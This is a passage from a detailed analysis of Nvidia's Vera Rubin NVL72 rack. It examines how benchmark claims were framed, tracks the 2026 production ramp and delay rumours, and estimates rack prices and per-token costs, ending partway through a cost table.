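Throughput per megawatt also depends on which GPUs are counted. InferenceX normally counts only the power of the GPUs that write answers. CoreWeave also counted those that read prompts, so Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their Blackwell results to match. If a third of the GPUs read prompts, leaving them out makes a system look 1.5 times as efficient as it is. Ibarra and colleagues read the axis of CoreWeave's chart as throughput per megawatt, but CoreWeave's own description refers to throughput per GPU.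 A Vera Rubin rack needs up to 227 kW and a Grace Blackwell rack about 130 kW, so ten times the throughput per GPU would be less than six times the throughput per megawatt.

The megawatt figures in these comparisons are also estimates of the power a site has to reserve for each rack, including cooling and losses, rather than measurements taken during the test.

Press reports dropped most of these conditions. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the gain as roughly ten times over the GB200, and its summary does not mention a response speed. The headline of *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives 800,000 tokens per second for Vera Rubin and 80,000 for the GB200 "at The Same 150MW". The "150MW" is almost certainly a misreading of 150 tokens per second per user. At 150 MW, 800,000 tokens per second would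 be only about 5,300 per megawatt, but Ibarra and colleagues give more than 96,000 per megawatt even at 300 tokens per second per user, where Rubin is far less efficient.

### The preview entry in MLPerf Inference

MLPerf is a family of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run them on their own machines under common rules, and the other participants can examine the results before publication. Nvidia first entered Vera Rubin in MLPerf Inference v6.1, published in September 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin achieved up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300.

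The complete results are less dramatic. NVIDIA lists seven models for that round, with Rubin results for two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL handles text and images, and the test uses it to classify products in an online shop's catalogue. Each model has three versions of the test. In the offline version, all requests are available from the start and there is no time limit. In the server version of the DeepSeek test, the first token has to arrive within 2 seconds and later ones at intervals of at most 80 milliseconds, or at least 12.5 tokens per second. The interactive version tightens these limits to 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds, or 67 tokens per second. The table gives the throughput of each rack or group of racks divided by its number of GPUs.

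| Test | Rubin, per GPU | GB300, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 16,435 tokens/s | 9,393 tokens/s | 1.7x |
| DeepSeek R1, server | 16,332 tokens/s | 7,042 tokens/s | 2.3x |
| DeepSeek R1, interactive | 9,066 tokens/s | 3,612 tokens/s | 2.5x |
| Qwen3-VL, offline | 33.2 samples/s | 18.1 samples/s | 1.8x |
| Qwen3-VL, server (12-second limit) | 32.3 queries/s | 16.8 queries/s | 1.9x |
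| Qwen3-VL, interactive (1.5-second limit) | 18.2 queries/s | 4.8 queries/s | 3.7x |

The advertised 3.7 is the best of six results, and the other five lie between 1.7 and 2.5. For both models, Rubin's lead grows as the time limit gets tighter, which fits CoreWeave's data. On DeepSeek R1, Rubin lost less than 1% of its throughput between the offline and server tests, while the GB300 lost 25%.

Two of the GB300 results come from four racks with 288 GPUs in total. This hardly affects the comparison, because NVIDIA reports that the four racks averaged 99% of the throughput of a single rack running alone.

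These results cannot confirm or refute a claim about performance per megawatt, because MLPerf treats power as a separate, optional measurement and Nvidia's table does not include it. If both racks had drawn their maximum power, taking 140 kW as the maximum for the GB300, the ratios per watt would be only 1.1 to 2.3. The true ratios may well be higher, because Nvidia's own power tests showed that a Vera Rubin rack can run DeepSeek R1 on much less than its maximum power.

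NVIDIA marks the Rubin results as preview submissions. Under MLCommons' general rules, a preview system does not have to be on sale yet, but it must run the same models and meet the same accuracy and time limits as other entries in its division. For DeepSeek R1, the answers had to be at least 99% as accurate as those of the 16-bit version. This is a useful check on four-bit numbers, and CoreWeave's post lacks it. Once customers can get the system, NVIDIA must enter it again in a later round and roughly match the earlier score, or the preview result becomes invalid.

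A preview entry is good evidence that a working rack reached the score. The company does not have to reveal what the racks cost or show that it has delivered any. The runs last minutes or hours, so they do not test whether the rack would keep up that speed for a month.

### Claims about agents

AI agents are a harder test because their prompts keep growing. AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis, a typical session has 65 turns, and in a typical turn the model reads 142,000 tokens and writes only 444. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so performance depends heavily on how well a system reuses its KV cache, which a test with an 8,000-token prompt and a single answer doesn't measure.

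In August, Nvidia reported that Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on this workload, at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* restates this as "30x more agentic work for the same energy footprint", omitting the "up to" and the response speed. Nvidia made the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them when Nvidia published them.

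A factor of 30 is far greater than any difference between the chips. Rubin has no more memory than the GB300, and that memory is only 2.8 times as fast, even by Nvidia's January target. Most likely, the GB300 was close to its limit at 160 tokens per second. In the invented example, machine B's lead passes 30 times just below 109 tokens per second, although its memory is only twice as fast. Long conversations would bring a real system to that limit sooner because the system must read more stored data for each token. An operator running agents at a third of that speed should expect a much smaller gain.

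AgentX also doesn't measure how much the Vera CPU speeds up an agent's tools. It reproduces the pauses from the original sessions while the agent ran its tools, so a faster CPU would not shorten them. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports Nvidia's separate claims for the Vera CPU, which are 1.9 times the agent performance and a sixfold improvement in latency over x86 alternatives. These gains cannot simply be multiplied by the GPU figures, because a user's total wait includes both CPU and GPU work.

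When answers are short, the wait for the first token matters as much as the speed afterwards. Suppose an agent waits 2 seconds and then receives 444 tokens at 160 per second. The answer takes 4.8 seconds, so the average speed is only 93 tokens per second. AgentX reports speeds both with and without the initial wait, and a buyer has to know which one a chart shows. SemiAnalysis compared GB200 and GB300 racks and found that tuning a rack for higher throughput can lengthen the wait for the first token, a delay that the throughput chart does not show.

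The figure from November comes from MLPerf Endpoints, which sends requests to a running service and records how throughput and waiting times change as the number of users rises. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports "more than 10x generational gains" in throughput per watt for agents. The test has common rules and produces a whole curve, so it is a better basis for the claim than a company's private measurement. But the headline figure again reduces the curve to one number. Before relying on that number, readers should check the Blackwell version, the model and the response speed in NVIDIA (2026), the company's technical account of the test.

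### The training claim

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. In the v6.1 results of 16 November, NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin achieved up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. The January claim compared Vera Rubin with the older GB200. In the previous round, NVIDIA found the GB300 up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of GPUs. Together, these results suggest that Vera Rubin is at most 3.2 times as fast as the GB200, and probably less, because the two best results may come from different models.

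At 3.2 times the speed, a job that needed 1,000 GB200 GPUs would need about 310 Rubin GPUs. Kress's claim in February implied it would need 250. The published results support a large saving, but a smaller one than she announced.

They do not refute her claim, because Nvidia's projection was for a much larger job. The largest mixture-of-experts model in the June round was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the 10 trillion in the projection. At the larger size, communication between GPUs takes up more of the time, and large clusters use their GPUs less efficiently than small ones. If one Rubin GPU did the work of 3.5 GB200s, and the larger Blackwell cluster lost an extra eighth of its speed to communication, the ratio would be four. This is plausible, but Nvidia has to show it with a training run on that scale. Its fastest DeepSeek-V3 result in June took two minutes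 on 8,192 GPUs, whereas the projection assumes a month of training, during which hardware will certainly fail.

Reports of the November results differ slightly. Koparkar writes that Nvidia "swept every" test, while Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, says the Vera Rubin rack set records in six of the seven tests. Both can be right if Nvidia's fastest result in the seventh test came from a Blackwell system.

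### Chips, memory, connections and software

Blackwell's results show how much software can improve performance. NVIDIA published scores for DeepSeek R1 in September 2025, when the model was new to MLPerf. A year later the same types of GPU were more than twice as fast in the server test.

| Server test, tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 | September 2026 | Gain | Rubin compared with the 2025 score | Rubin compared with the 2026 score |
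|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,327 | 5,550 | 2.4x | 7.0x | 2.9x |
| GB300 | 2,907 | 7,042 | 2.4x | 5.6x | 2.3x |

Nvidia could have advertised the same Rubin score as a 7x or a 2.3x gain, depending on the baseline. Most of Blackwell's increase must come from software, since the chips did not change, although the later entries also used more racks. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits software alone with a gain of up to 2.7x on the GB300 in a single round. SiliconANGLE reports that the GB200's throughput per megawatt rose more than fourfold in three months.

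The gains then slowed. In the offline test, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens per second for 288 GB300 GPUs in April 2026, and the September figure was 8% higher.

The remaining difference comes from hardware, but it is hard to divide up because nobody can put Blackwell's memory into a Rubin GPU. The specifications give some idea of what each part could add:

- **Arithmetic** is 3.5 times as fast as on the GB200 at four-bit precision and probably about 2.3 times as fast as on the GB300. This helps most with training and with reading prompts. Ibarra and colleagues add that Rubin also doubles the rate of a 16-bit operation, the exponential, that models need when they weigh up earlier tokens.
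- **Memory** is 2.8 times as fast as on Blackwell by Nvidia's January target, which Ibarra and colleagues used, or 2.4 times by the lower figure Nvidia published in October. This helps most with writing answers, and at high response speeds it can raise throughput by far more than either ratio, as it did for machine B.
- **NVLink** carries twice as much data as on Blackwell by the January target, or 1.7 times as much by the October figure. Rubin GPUs also need fewer messages back and forth for each transfer, according to Ibarra and colleagues, which matters when the GPUs exchange many small pieces of data.

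In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index for the research group Epoch AI that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Such an index is useful for a first comparison, but it cannot measure how well the software uses the hardware.

At 150 tokens per second, the tenfold lead CoreWeave reported for Rubin shrinks to between two and four times when the comparison is with a GB300 running current software. Roughly a factor of 2.5 to 5 therefore came from the older baseline, mostly its software. The rest came from Rubin's hardware, including the effect of Blackwell approaching its limit.

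Better software can raise that limit. In August SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that keeps the GPU running continuously instead of starting thousands of small routines one after another. With it, a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs gave a user of the GLM-5 model 340 tokens per second. The best earlier result, on a GB300 rack, was 181. TileRT could serve only one user at a time, so it does not make Blackwell cheap at these speeds. But it shows that a speed marked "impossible" on a Blackwell chart may be achievable with software that nobody has written yet.

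Rubin's scores will probably rise too. Ibarra and colleagues found no sign that CoreWeave had used Rubin's new option for skipping half the intermediate values. Another new feature stores each parameter in about 3.1 bits instead of the 4.5 that NVFP4 needs with its scale factors, which would reduce the parameter data Rubin has to read by about 30%. Both features could affect the quality of the answers. But Rubin starts with software already tuned for Blackwell, so it may improve less than Blackwell did in its first year.

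Almost all these numbers come from Nvidia or its customers. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* criticizes Nvidia's reinforcement learning figures for the same reason, but credits the company for publishing the model and method so others can repeat the test. A company planning to spend millions should run its own tests.

### A test for buyers

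The test needs a Vera Rubin rack and the best Blackwell system the buyer could get instead. Both should run current software, and engineers should have had time to tune them.

1. **Use your own workload.** Record at least a day of real requests, with their lengths and arrival times and the pauses while agents use tools. Remove private data, then replay the same recording on both systems. Do not shorten the conversations, because that would hide the cost of storing them.
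2. **Fix the response speed.** Decide how long users may wait for the first token and how fast the rest must arrive, and require 99% of requests to meet both limits. Add users until the system fails, then note the throughput just before that point. Repeat this at half and at double the speed to see how quickly the ratio changes.
3. **Require the same accuracy.** Score the answers from both systems on the same questions, with the number formats and shortcuts you would use in service. A thousand questions are too few to detect a small loss. If about 80% of the answers are right, chance alone typically moves the score by more than one percentage point, which is more than the loss MLPerf allows for DeepSeek R1. Several thousand questions are better.
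4. **Measure power at the rack.** Read the meters on the rack's power supply throughout the run, and add a share for cooling and outside network switches. Divide the tokens by the energy. A rack that averages 200,000 tokens per second at 180 kW produces 4 million tokens per kilowatt-hour. If the site has to reserve 227 kW for that rack, calculate the throughput per reserved megawatt as well, because that determines how many racks will fit.
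5. **Run it for at least a week.** Use the warmest coolant you expect in summer, and leave the failures in. Count only the requests that finished correctly and on time, and include the hours when a tray was out of service. A rack that is three times as fast but stands idle for a tenth of the week is only 2.7 times as productive.

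## Tracking the move from samples to volume shipments

Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026. Kress announced this on the 26 August earnings call, transcribed in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). August was within the window she had given in February and slightly earlier than the date Nvidia gave in May. The amount shipped is harder to check than the date because Nvidia described its progress differently each time, giving a season, a share of revenue, a list of customers and finally racks per month.

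### What each announcement committed Nvidia to

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it committed Nvidia to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Production shipments in the second half of the year | At least one shipment by 31 December | Met in August |
| 31 May | "Ramping into full production", with shipments to begin in the fall | At least one shipment by about 21 December | Met early |
| 26 August | Vera Rubin to provide about 20% of data-centre revenue in the current quarter | About $20 billion of sales by 25 October | Nearly $20 billion |
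| 17 November | The NVL72 "has shipped", and racks are running at five named clouds | Nothing new, since it describes past events | The clouds' own announcements support it |
| 1 December | Shipments of more than 1,000 racks a month | Nothing new, since it describes a current rate | Nvidia's next quarterly results will allow a rough check |

In its May release, NVIDIA said production spanned more than 350 factories in 30 countries, but it gave no output figure. It also listed 29 companies as in "full-scale production" of Vera Rubin, though some of them, such as MinIO, sell storage software and do not build racks. The only firm commitment was to start production shipments in the fall.

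By August the phrase "full production" had become almost useless as a guide to progress. Nvidia's results release of 26 August quoted Huang as saying that Vera Rubin was "now in full production", but the business news site Verdict, summarising the same results, reported Nvidia as saying that the platform was still ramping into full production. On the call, Kress said that the Groq 3 LPX rack was in full production but would ship in volume only later in the quarter. Nvidia evidently uses the phrase for products that it has not yet shipped in volume, which supports the guess that the phrase referred to making chips when Nvidia used it in January.

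Kress's August forecast was the first to include a quantity. She gave it as a share of data-centre revenue, so the dollar amount has to come from Nvidia's other figures. The company expected total revenue of $108 billion, and its business outside data centres had brought in $7.2 billion in the previous quarter. If that stayed the same:

($108 billion − $7.2 billion) × 20% = $20.2 billion

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives the same figure in round numbers.

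Kress put Vera Rubin's revenue at nearly $20 billion on the November call, according to the Chinese translation in *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) rounds the figure up. Total data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, so Vera Rubin's share was a little under 19%. Nvidia met the forecast in dollars and narrowly missed it as a percentage, because its other data-centre products sold better than expected. Vera Rubin contributed nothing to the extra $7 billion or so, which fits Kress's statement in August that supply was the bottleneck.

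Kress was less accurate about who would buy. In August she expected most of the quarter's growth to come from smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments, with growth at the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, picking up later as the supply of Vera Rubin increased. Instead, sales to hyperscalers rose 23% and sales to the other group rose 18%. She attributed the hyperscalers' growth partly to Vera Rubin, so they probably received more of the early racks than she had expected.

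NVIDIA said in the headline points of its November release that the NVL72 "has shipped". TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces the rest, which lists racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius, and racks "coming online soon" at SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI business.

Verdict shows that Nvidia had named the same five cloud providers in August. All five had received at least one rack by the end of July, before production shipments began, so the August list may have referred to sample racks. The list then stayed the same through a quarter in which Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin, so a list of customers reveals very little about volume.

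### The delay reports of June and July

Lee (2026) reported in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* that companies in Nvidia's server supply chain rejected doubts about the schedule, which were already circulating in June. The companies expected the changeover from Blackwell to finish by the end of that month and business to pick up in the third quarter.

Doubts continued, and by mid-July there were reports that manufacturing problems could delay the new systems. At a developer event in Tokyo on 15 July, Huang told reporters that these claims were "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). He also promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

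"Manufacturing problems" could mean anything from a flawed chip to a shortage of connectors. The public evidence of difficulty that summer concerns memory. There were doubts about Samsung's HBM4, and Nvidia reportedly asked for shorter stacks.

The suppliers and Huang both had reason to deny a rumour of delay whether or not it was true, because such a rumour can lead customers to postpone orders and investors to sell shares. Later shipments are better evidence than their statements.

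Huang was right about the start date. Production shipments began within about six weeks of his denial, earlier than Nvidia had promised in May, so Vera Rubin did not miss its 2026 launch.

A prediction that early volumes would be smaller than planned is harder to judge. Nvidia gave no figure for Vera Rubin's volume until 26 August, after the delay reports, so its forecast of about $20 billion may already have included a reduction. Meeting that forecast shows that production went to plan from late August onwards, but not what Nvidia had planned in the spring.

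The reports may also have been right about a manufacturing problem but wrong about its effect. If suppliers cannot make enough fast memory, a company can ship late or accept slower memory. The lower bandwidth Nvidia published in October suggests it may have accepted slower memory. A buyer who had planned around 22 TB/s received the racks on time but with less bandwidth than Nvidia had advertised.

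The suppliers correctly forecast that Vera Rubin would begin to ship in the third quarter, but they were wrong that the changeover would finish by the end of June. Taiwanese server makers were still waiting for volume production in late August.

### Doubts about the 2027 racks

Another rumour that summer concerned a different product. Rubin Ultra is the successor that Nvidia plans for 2027, and Kyber is the name of a new rack design for it. Shilov's July article mentions rumours that the Kyber NVL144 rack would slip from 2027 to 2028, and notes that Huang did not address them when he defended the roadmap. (This is not the NVL144 of 2025, which was an earlier name for the NVL72.)

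Problems with Kyber would not mean that the NVL72 was late, because the NVL72 uses the same basic rack design as Grace Blackwell. Kyber is a new rack that needs its own tests of power, cooling and connections, so it could be behind schedule despite the August shipments.

When Nvidia reported results in November, it still planned to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). This makes a long delay to the chips less likely but does not show whether the rumour about the rack is true. Nvidia could in principle release Rubin Ultra GPUs in 2027 in an existing type of rack and introduce Kyber later. A buyer choosing between an NVL72 now and a Kyber rack next year should therefore ask for a delivery date for the rack itself.

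### The gap between Blackwell and Vera Rubin orders

A server maker's output can fall during a change of generation even when demand is strong. Suppose a factory builds 300 Blackwell racks a month. It cuts this to 200 to free space and staff for Vera Rubin, but completes only 20 of the new racks in the first month because parts arrive slowly and each rack needs more testing. Its total output has fallen from 300 racks to 220. Customers can deepen the drop by postponing purchases until the new product arrives.

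Taiwan's server makers were in this position in August. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reported that three kinds of business were cushioning the shortfall:

- **Grace Blackwell racks**, which Nvidia was still selling.
- **Servers with custom AI chips**, mainly for Google and Amazon Web Services. The industry calls these chips ASICs, short for application-specific integrated circuits.
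- **General-purpose servers**, which run on ordinary CPUs.

Custom chips compete with Nvidia's, so this work made the server makers less dependent on Nvidia's schedule, which Blackwell orders could not do. AI agents may have contributed to the orders for general-purpose servers. Kress said on the August call that agents were increasing demand for data-centre CPUs.

Nvidia's own accounts show no comparable dip. Its data-centre revenue rose by 18% to $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July, before it had made any production shipments of Vera Rubin. Kress attributed the growth at hyperscalers to Blackwell. Timing may explain the difference. Nvidia sells many of its chips and boards to server makers, which need weeks to turn them into racks, so a pause may appear in a server maker's accounts and not in Nvidia's. Some companies may also have lost Blackwell work earlier than others.

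A Taiwanese server maker's monthly revenue is useful for tracking Vera Rubin only if the company also says how much came from the platform. Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month, which makes it a popular early indicator, but in the summer of 2026 a server maker's total could rise because Google had ordered more custom servers.

### How to test a production claim

A statement that a product is "in production" or "shipping" could refer to any of five stages, and each needs its own evidence.

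| Stage | Good evidence | Evidence for Vera Rubin | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Deliveries of GPUs and memory, or a rise in Nvidia's inventory | SK hynix reportedly began volume HBM4 shipments in late June. Nvidia's inventory reached $32 billion in July | Whether anyone has built a rack |
| Racks assembled | Output figures from server makers | Nvidia said on 31 May that server makers were building systems "at scale", without giving a number | Whether the racks passed their tests |
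| Racks shipped | Revenue from the product, or delivery reports from buyers | Nearly $20 billion of revenue by 25 October | Whether the racks have power and cooling |
| Racks running | A named operator that describes the work its racks are doing | Google Cloud had a system running for Ineffable Intelligence by 21 July | How many racks are running |
| Cloud service on general sale | A listing that any customer can order from | CoreWeave's service from 1 October, and later those of Google Cloud and Oracle | Whether any capacity is free |

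Kress said that Nvidia's inventory had risen in preparation for the launch. The total also includes parts for Blackwell and other products, so the rise shows that Nvidia was stocking up but not how many Rubin GPUs were ready.

Revenue is probably the best public evidence of shipments, because auditors check annual accounts and misreporting has legal consequences. However, it does not show how many racks have shipped. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers parts to a server maker, weeks before the finished rack reaches a data centre. Revenue from "Vera Rubin" could also include eight-GPU boards, separate Vera CPUs and network equipment.

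The stages do not always happen in order. Racks were running at Microsoft and CoreWeave months before production shipments began, because those companies had early hardware. A photograph of a running rack therefore shows that the design works but gives almost no information about shipment volume.

Getting delivered racks running can also take much longer than manufacturing them. Nvidia announced at its conference in Washington on 1 December that it plans to supply, with Foxconn, a container that holds seven Vera Rubin racks and their cooling. According to 박, Nvidia said the container could cut construction time from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site was ready. If a conventional site takes six months, many of the racks Nvidia shipped in the autumn could still be waiting for power or cooling in December.

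General availability, which means that customers no longer need an invitation to a trial, is the most useful stage for a company that wants to rent. By 17 November, Nvidia had reported general availability for Vera Rubin on Oracle's cloud and for A5X, Google Cloud's service based on the platform. Customers may still have to wait, since Kress said in August that every cloud was using all of its Nvidia hardware.

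### What 1,000 racks a month amounts to

Ian Buck gave the December figure at the same conference in Washington. 박 reports that the racks were going to both the large cloud companies and newer ones that specialise in AI. If every rack is an NVL72, the conversion is simple:

1,000 racks × 72 GPUs = 72,000 GPUs a month

1,000 racks × 36 CPUs = 36,000 CPUs a month

The December rate is about 2,400 GPUs a day, or 864,000 a year if sustained. Amazon Web Services plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 83,000 a month. Not all of those will be Rubin GPUs, but Nvidia has to raise its output well above the December rate to serve its other customers too.

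Customers also have to find sites with enough power for the racks. At 360 racks for each 100 MW of site power, the figure from the earlier installation example, they need about 280 MW of new capacity every month, or about 3.3 GW if that rate continued for a year.

Buck's number is a rate at one moment, so it does not reveal how many racks Nvidia had shipped in total. The third-quarter revenue allows an estimate. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity from Vera Rubin at $40 billion for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Nearly $20 billion of sales would then fill half a gigawatt:

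$20 billion ÷ $40 billion per gigawatt = 0.5 gigawatts

0.5 gigawatts × 3,600 racks per gigawatt = 1,800 racks

With the denser arrangement Nvidia advertises, 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, the estimate would be about 2,800 racks. Neither estimate is precise, because the $40 billion includes several kinds of network equipment and Groq racks, which many customers will not buy. Customers who bought fewer of these extras would have received more racks for the same money.

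These estimates are surprisingly high compared with Buck's figure. If shipments had risen steadily from zero at the start of August to 1,000 racks a month at the start of December, Nvidia would have shipped only about 1,000 racks by 25 October. Some of the difference could be components Nvidia had sold to server makers but that were not yet in finished racks. Shipments may also have risen quickly in August and September and then levelled off, or the December rate may have been well above 1,000 a month, since Buck said "more than".

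Nvidia's next results will help narrow this down. Its fourth quarter runs for 14 weeks, one more than usual, and ends on 31 January 2027. At 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia would ship about 3,200 racks that quarter, which would bring in between $23 billion and $36 billion by the same two conversions. If Nvidia reports much less than $23 billion for Vera Rubin, the December figure was either a brief peak or a count that included cheaper kinds of rack.

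### The fastest ramp in Nvidia's history

In August, Kress said she expected Vera Rubin to be the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history, and in November the company announced that it was. In the translated call, she linked the claim to the nearly $20 billion of revenue in the first quarter of volume shipments. By that measure, Vera Rubin far outpaced Blackwell, which brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, its first with large sales. Nvidia had also described Blackwell's ramp as its fastest.

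Other measures give different answers.

| Measure | Vera Rubin | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first quarter of large sales | Nearly $20 billion | $11 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter | Under 19% | 31% |
| Data-centre capacity that this revenue represents | About 0.5 gigawatts | About 0.44 gigawatts |
| Time hyperscalers took to bring it into production | About a month | About two months |
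| Racks | More than 1,000 a month in December 2026 | About 1,000 a week in August 2025 |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in Blackwell's first big quarter, a third of the later figure. A company that doubles its sales every year tends to set a dollar record with each new product. As a share of Nvidia's sales, Blackwell grew considerably faster than Rubin.

Comparing the products by capacity removes some of the effect of higher prices. Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Dividing each product's first-quarter revenue by its revenue per gigawatt gives nearly the same capacity for both. The estimate is rough, especially for Blackwell, because its early revenue included products other than full racks. But it suggests that most of the increase in revenue came from selling more expensive equipment for each megawatt,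 and relatively little from equipping more data centres.

Apart from revenue, the best evidence for the claim is the speed of deployment. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. Buck also gave a figure of a month, but 박 describes it as the time between building the first production rack and supplying customers. The two accounts may be versions of the same statement, or they may refer to different intervals. Either way, Nvidia benefited from having made the difficult changes earlier. On the August call, Huang described Vera Rubin as the third generation of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and said the first had forced the company to reinvent its supply chain.

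By number of racks, the claim fails. Wccftech quotes Kress as saying in August 2025 that factories were producing about 1,000 racks a week during the ramp of the GB300. That is more than four times the rate Buck announced for Vera Rubin. (Her statement from May 2025 that the largest clouds were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week is hard to reconcile with this, and probably described all of them together.)

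The GB300 also reached that rate quickly. Factories switched to it in late July and early August 2025 and were back at full speed before the end of August, whereas Vera Rubin took about four months to reach a quarter of that output. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the GB300 shared the GB200's architecture and physical dimensions, so factories had much less to change. Nvidia presumably treats the GB300 as an update to Blackwell and leaves it out of the ranking. Weekly output is still more useful than the ranking to a buyer who mainly wants to know how soon racks will be plentiful, and in December 2026 Vera Rubin's output was still well below the GB300's.

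## Working out what a rack and a token cost

Nvidia does not publish a price for the NVL72, and in November it gave neither a shipment count nor an average selling price for Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Buyers get quotes privately from server makers, so the best public estimate is calculated from Nvidia's own figures for revenue per gigawatt. The result is about $7 million to $11 million a rack, including network equipment outside the rack, and the lower half of that range is more likely.

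### From a gigawatt to a rack

The figure of $40 billion in Nvidia revenue per gigawatt appears to originate in the earnings call of 26 August. According to FactSet's transcript, Kress gave it in her prepared remarks and Huang repeated it in three answers to analysts. Kress compared it with $25 billion for Blackwell and roughly $18 billion for Hopper.

The figure, which she called a "revenue opportunity", covers Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs, NVLink, InfiniBand or Ethernet networks and Groq chips. Huang said on the same call that the vast majority of data centres would use only NVL72 racks, without Groq chips, so most customers will presumably spend less than $40 billion per gigawatt.

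The sum works out to $40,000 per kilowatt. At full power a rack uses about 278 kW of a site's supply, counting its own 227 kW and its share of cooling, losses and outside equipment:

$40,000 per kW × 278 kW = $11.1 million

The figure is lower for operators who reserve less power per rack. On the August call, Kress also described a campus at Portsmouth, meant for OpenAI, where 4.25 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million GPUs. That is about 204 kW for every 72 GPUs.

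| Site power per rack | Basis | Implied Nvidia revenue per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 180 kW | Nvidia's densest arrangement, 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW | $7.2 million |
| 204 kW | The Portsmouth campus | $8.2 million |
| 278 kW | Full power reserved for every rack | $11.1 million |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The customer buys everything in Kress's list. Without Groq chips the revenue per rack would be lower.
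- A gigawatt means the power supplied to the whole site. If Kress meant only the power that reaches the computers, the top figure would be about $10 million.
- The Portsmouth campus uses Rubin GPUs. It may open with a later generation.
- The buyer pays roughly what Nvidia earns. In practice a server maker adds its own parts and profit.

If outside networking and Groq chips made up a fifth of the total, the rack alone would bring Nvidia roughly $6 million to $9 million. The one-fifth is a guess, since Kress did not break down the $40 billion.

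Ibarra and colleagues independently estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, which gives a way to check the price of a rack. For 72 GPUs, that is $2.25 million a year, or $11.3 million over five years. This total includes electricity and the building, so it leaves too little for an $11 million rack but enough for one at $7 million or $8 million.

At these prices, the nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the quarter to October is consistent with 1,800 to 2,800 racks, but this doesn't independently check the prices, because they and the rack count come from the same $40 billion. A better check uses the estimate of about 1,000 racks by late October, based on Buck's shipping rate. Dividing the sales by that estimate gives nearly $20 million a rack, far above the range, so either the revenue included parts for unfinished racks or the estimate is too low.

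### The cost of a million tokens

The formula is simple:

cost per million tokens = (hourly capital cost + hourly electricity and operating cost) ÷ millions of tokens sold per hour

Capital cost is the purchase price spread over the service life, the time the owner expects to use the rack. Utilisation is the share of the rack's capacity that produces tokens someone wants. The example below uses rounded values for a GB200 rack and a Vera Rubin rack.

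| Input | Grace Blackwell (GB200) | Vera Rubin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power per rack | 160 kW | 200 kW | Full power for the GB200; close to the Portsmouth figure for Rubin |
| Price with network | $4.0 million | $8.0 million | Kress's revenue per gigawatt |
| Service life of the rack | 5 years | 5 years | Assumption |
| Building and power supply | $3.2 million | $4.0 million | $20,000 per kW, spread over 15 years |
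| Electricity price | 8 cents per kWh | 8 cents per kWh | Assumption |
| Staff, repairs and software | $120,000 a year | $240,000 a year | Assumption, 3% of the price |
| Capacity | 400,000 tokens/s | 1.18 million tokens/s | MLPerf server test on DeepSeek R1, September 2026 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 60% | Assumption |

The building cost is based on Huang's figure of $60 billion for a complete gigawatt of data centre. Subtracting Nvidia's $40 billion leaves $20 billion for everything else. Using the same $20 billion for Blackwell is another assumption.

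| Cost per hour | Grace Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rack and network | $91 | $183 |
| Building and power supply | $24 | $30 |
| Electricity | $13 | $16 |
| Staff, repairs and software | $14 | $27 |
| **Total** | **$142** | **$256** |

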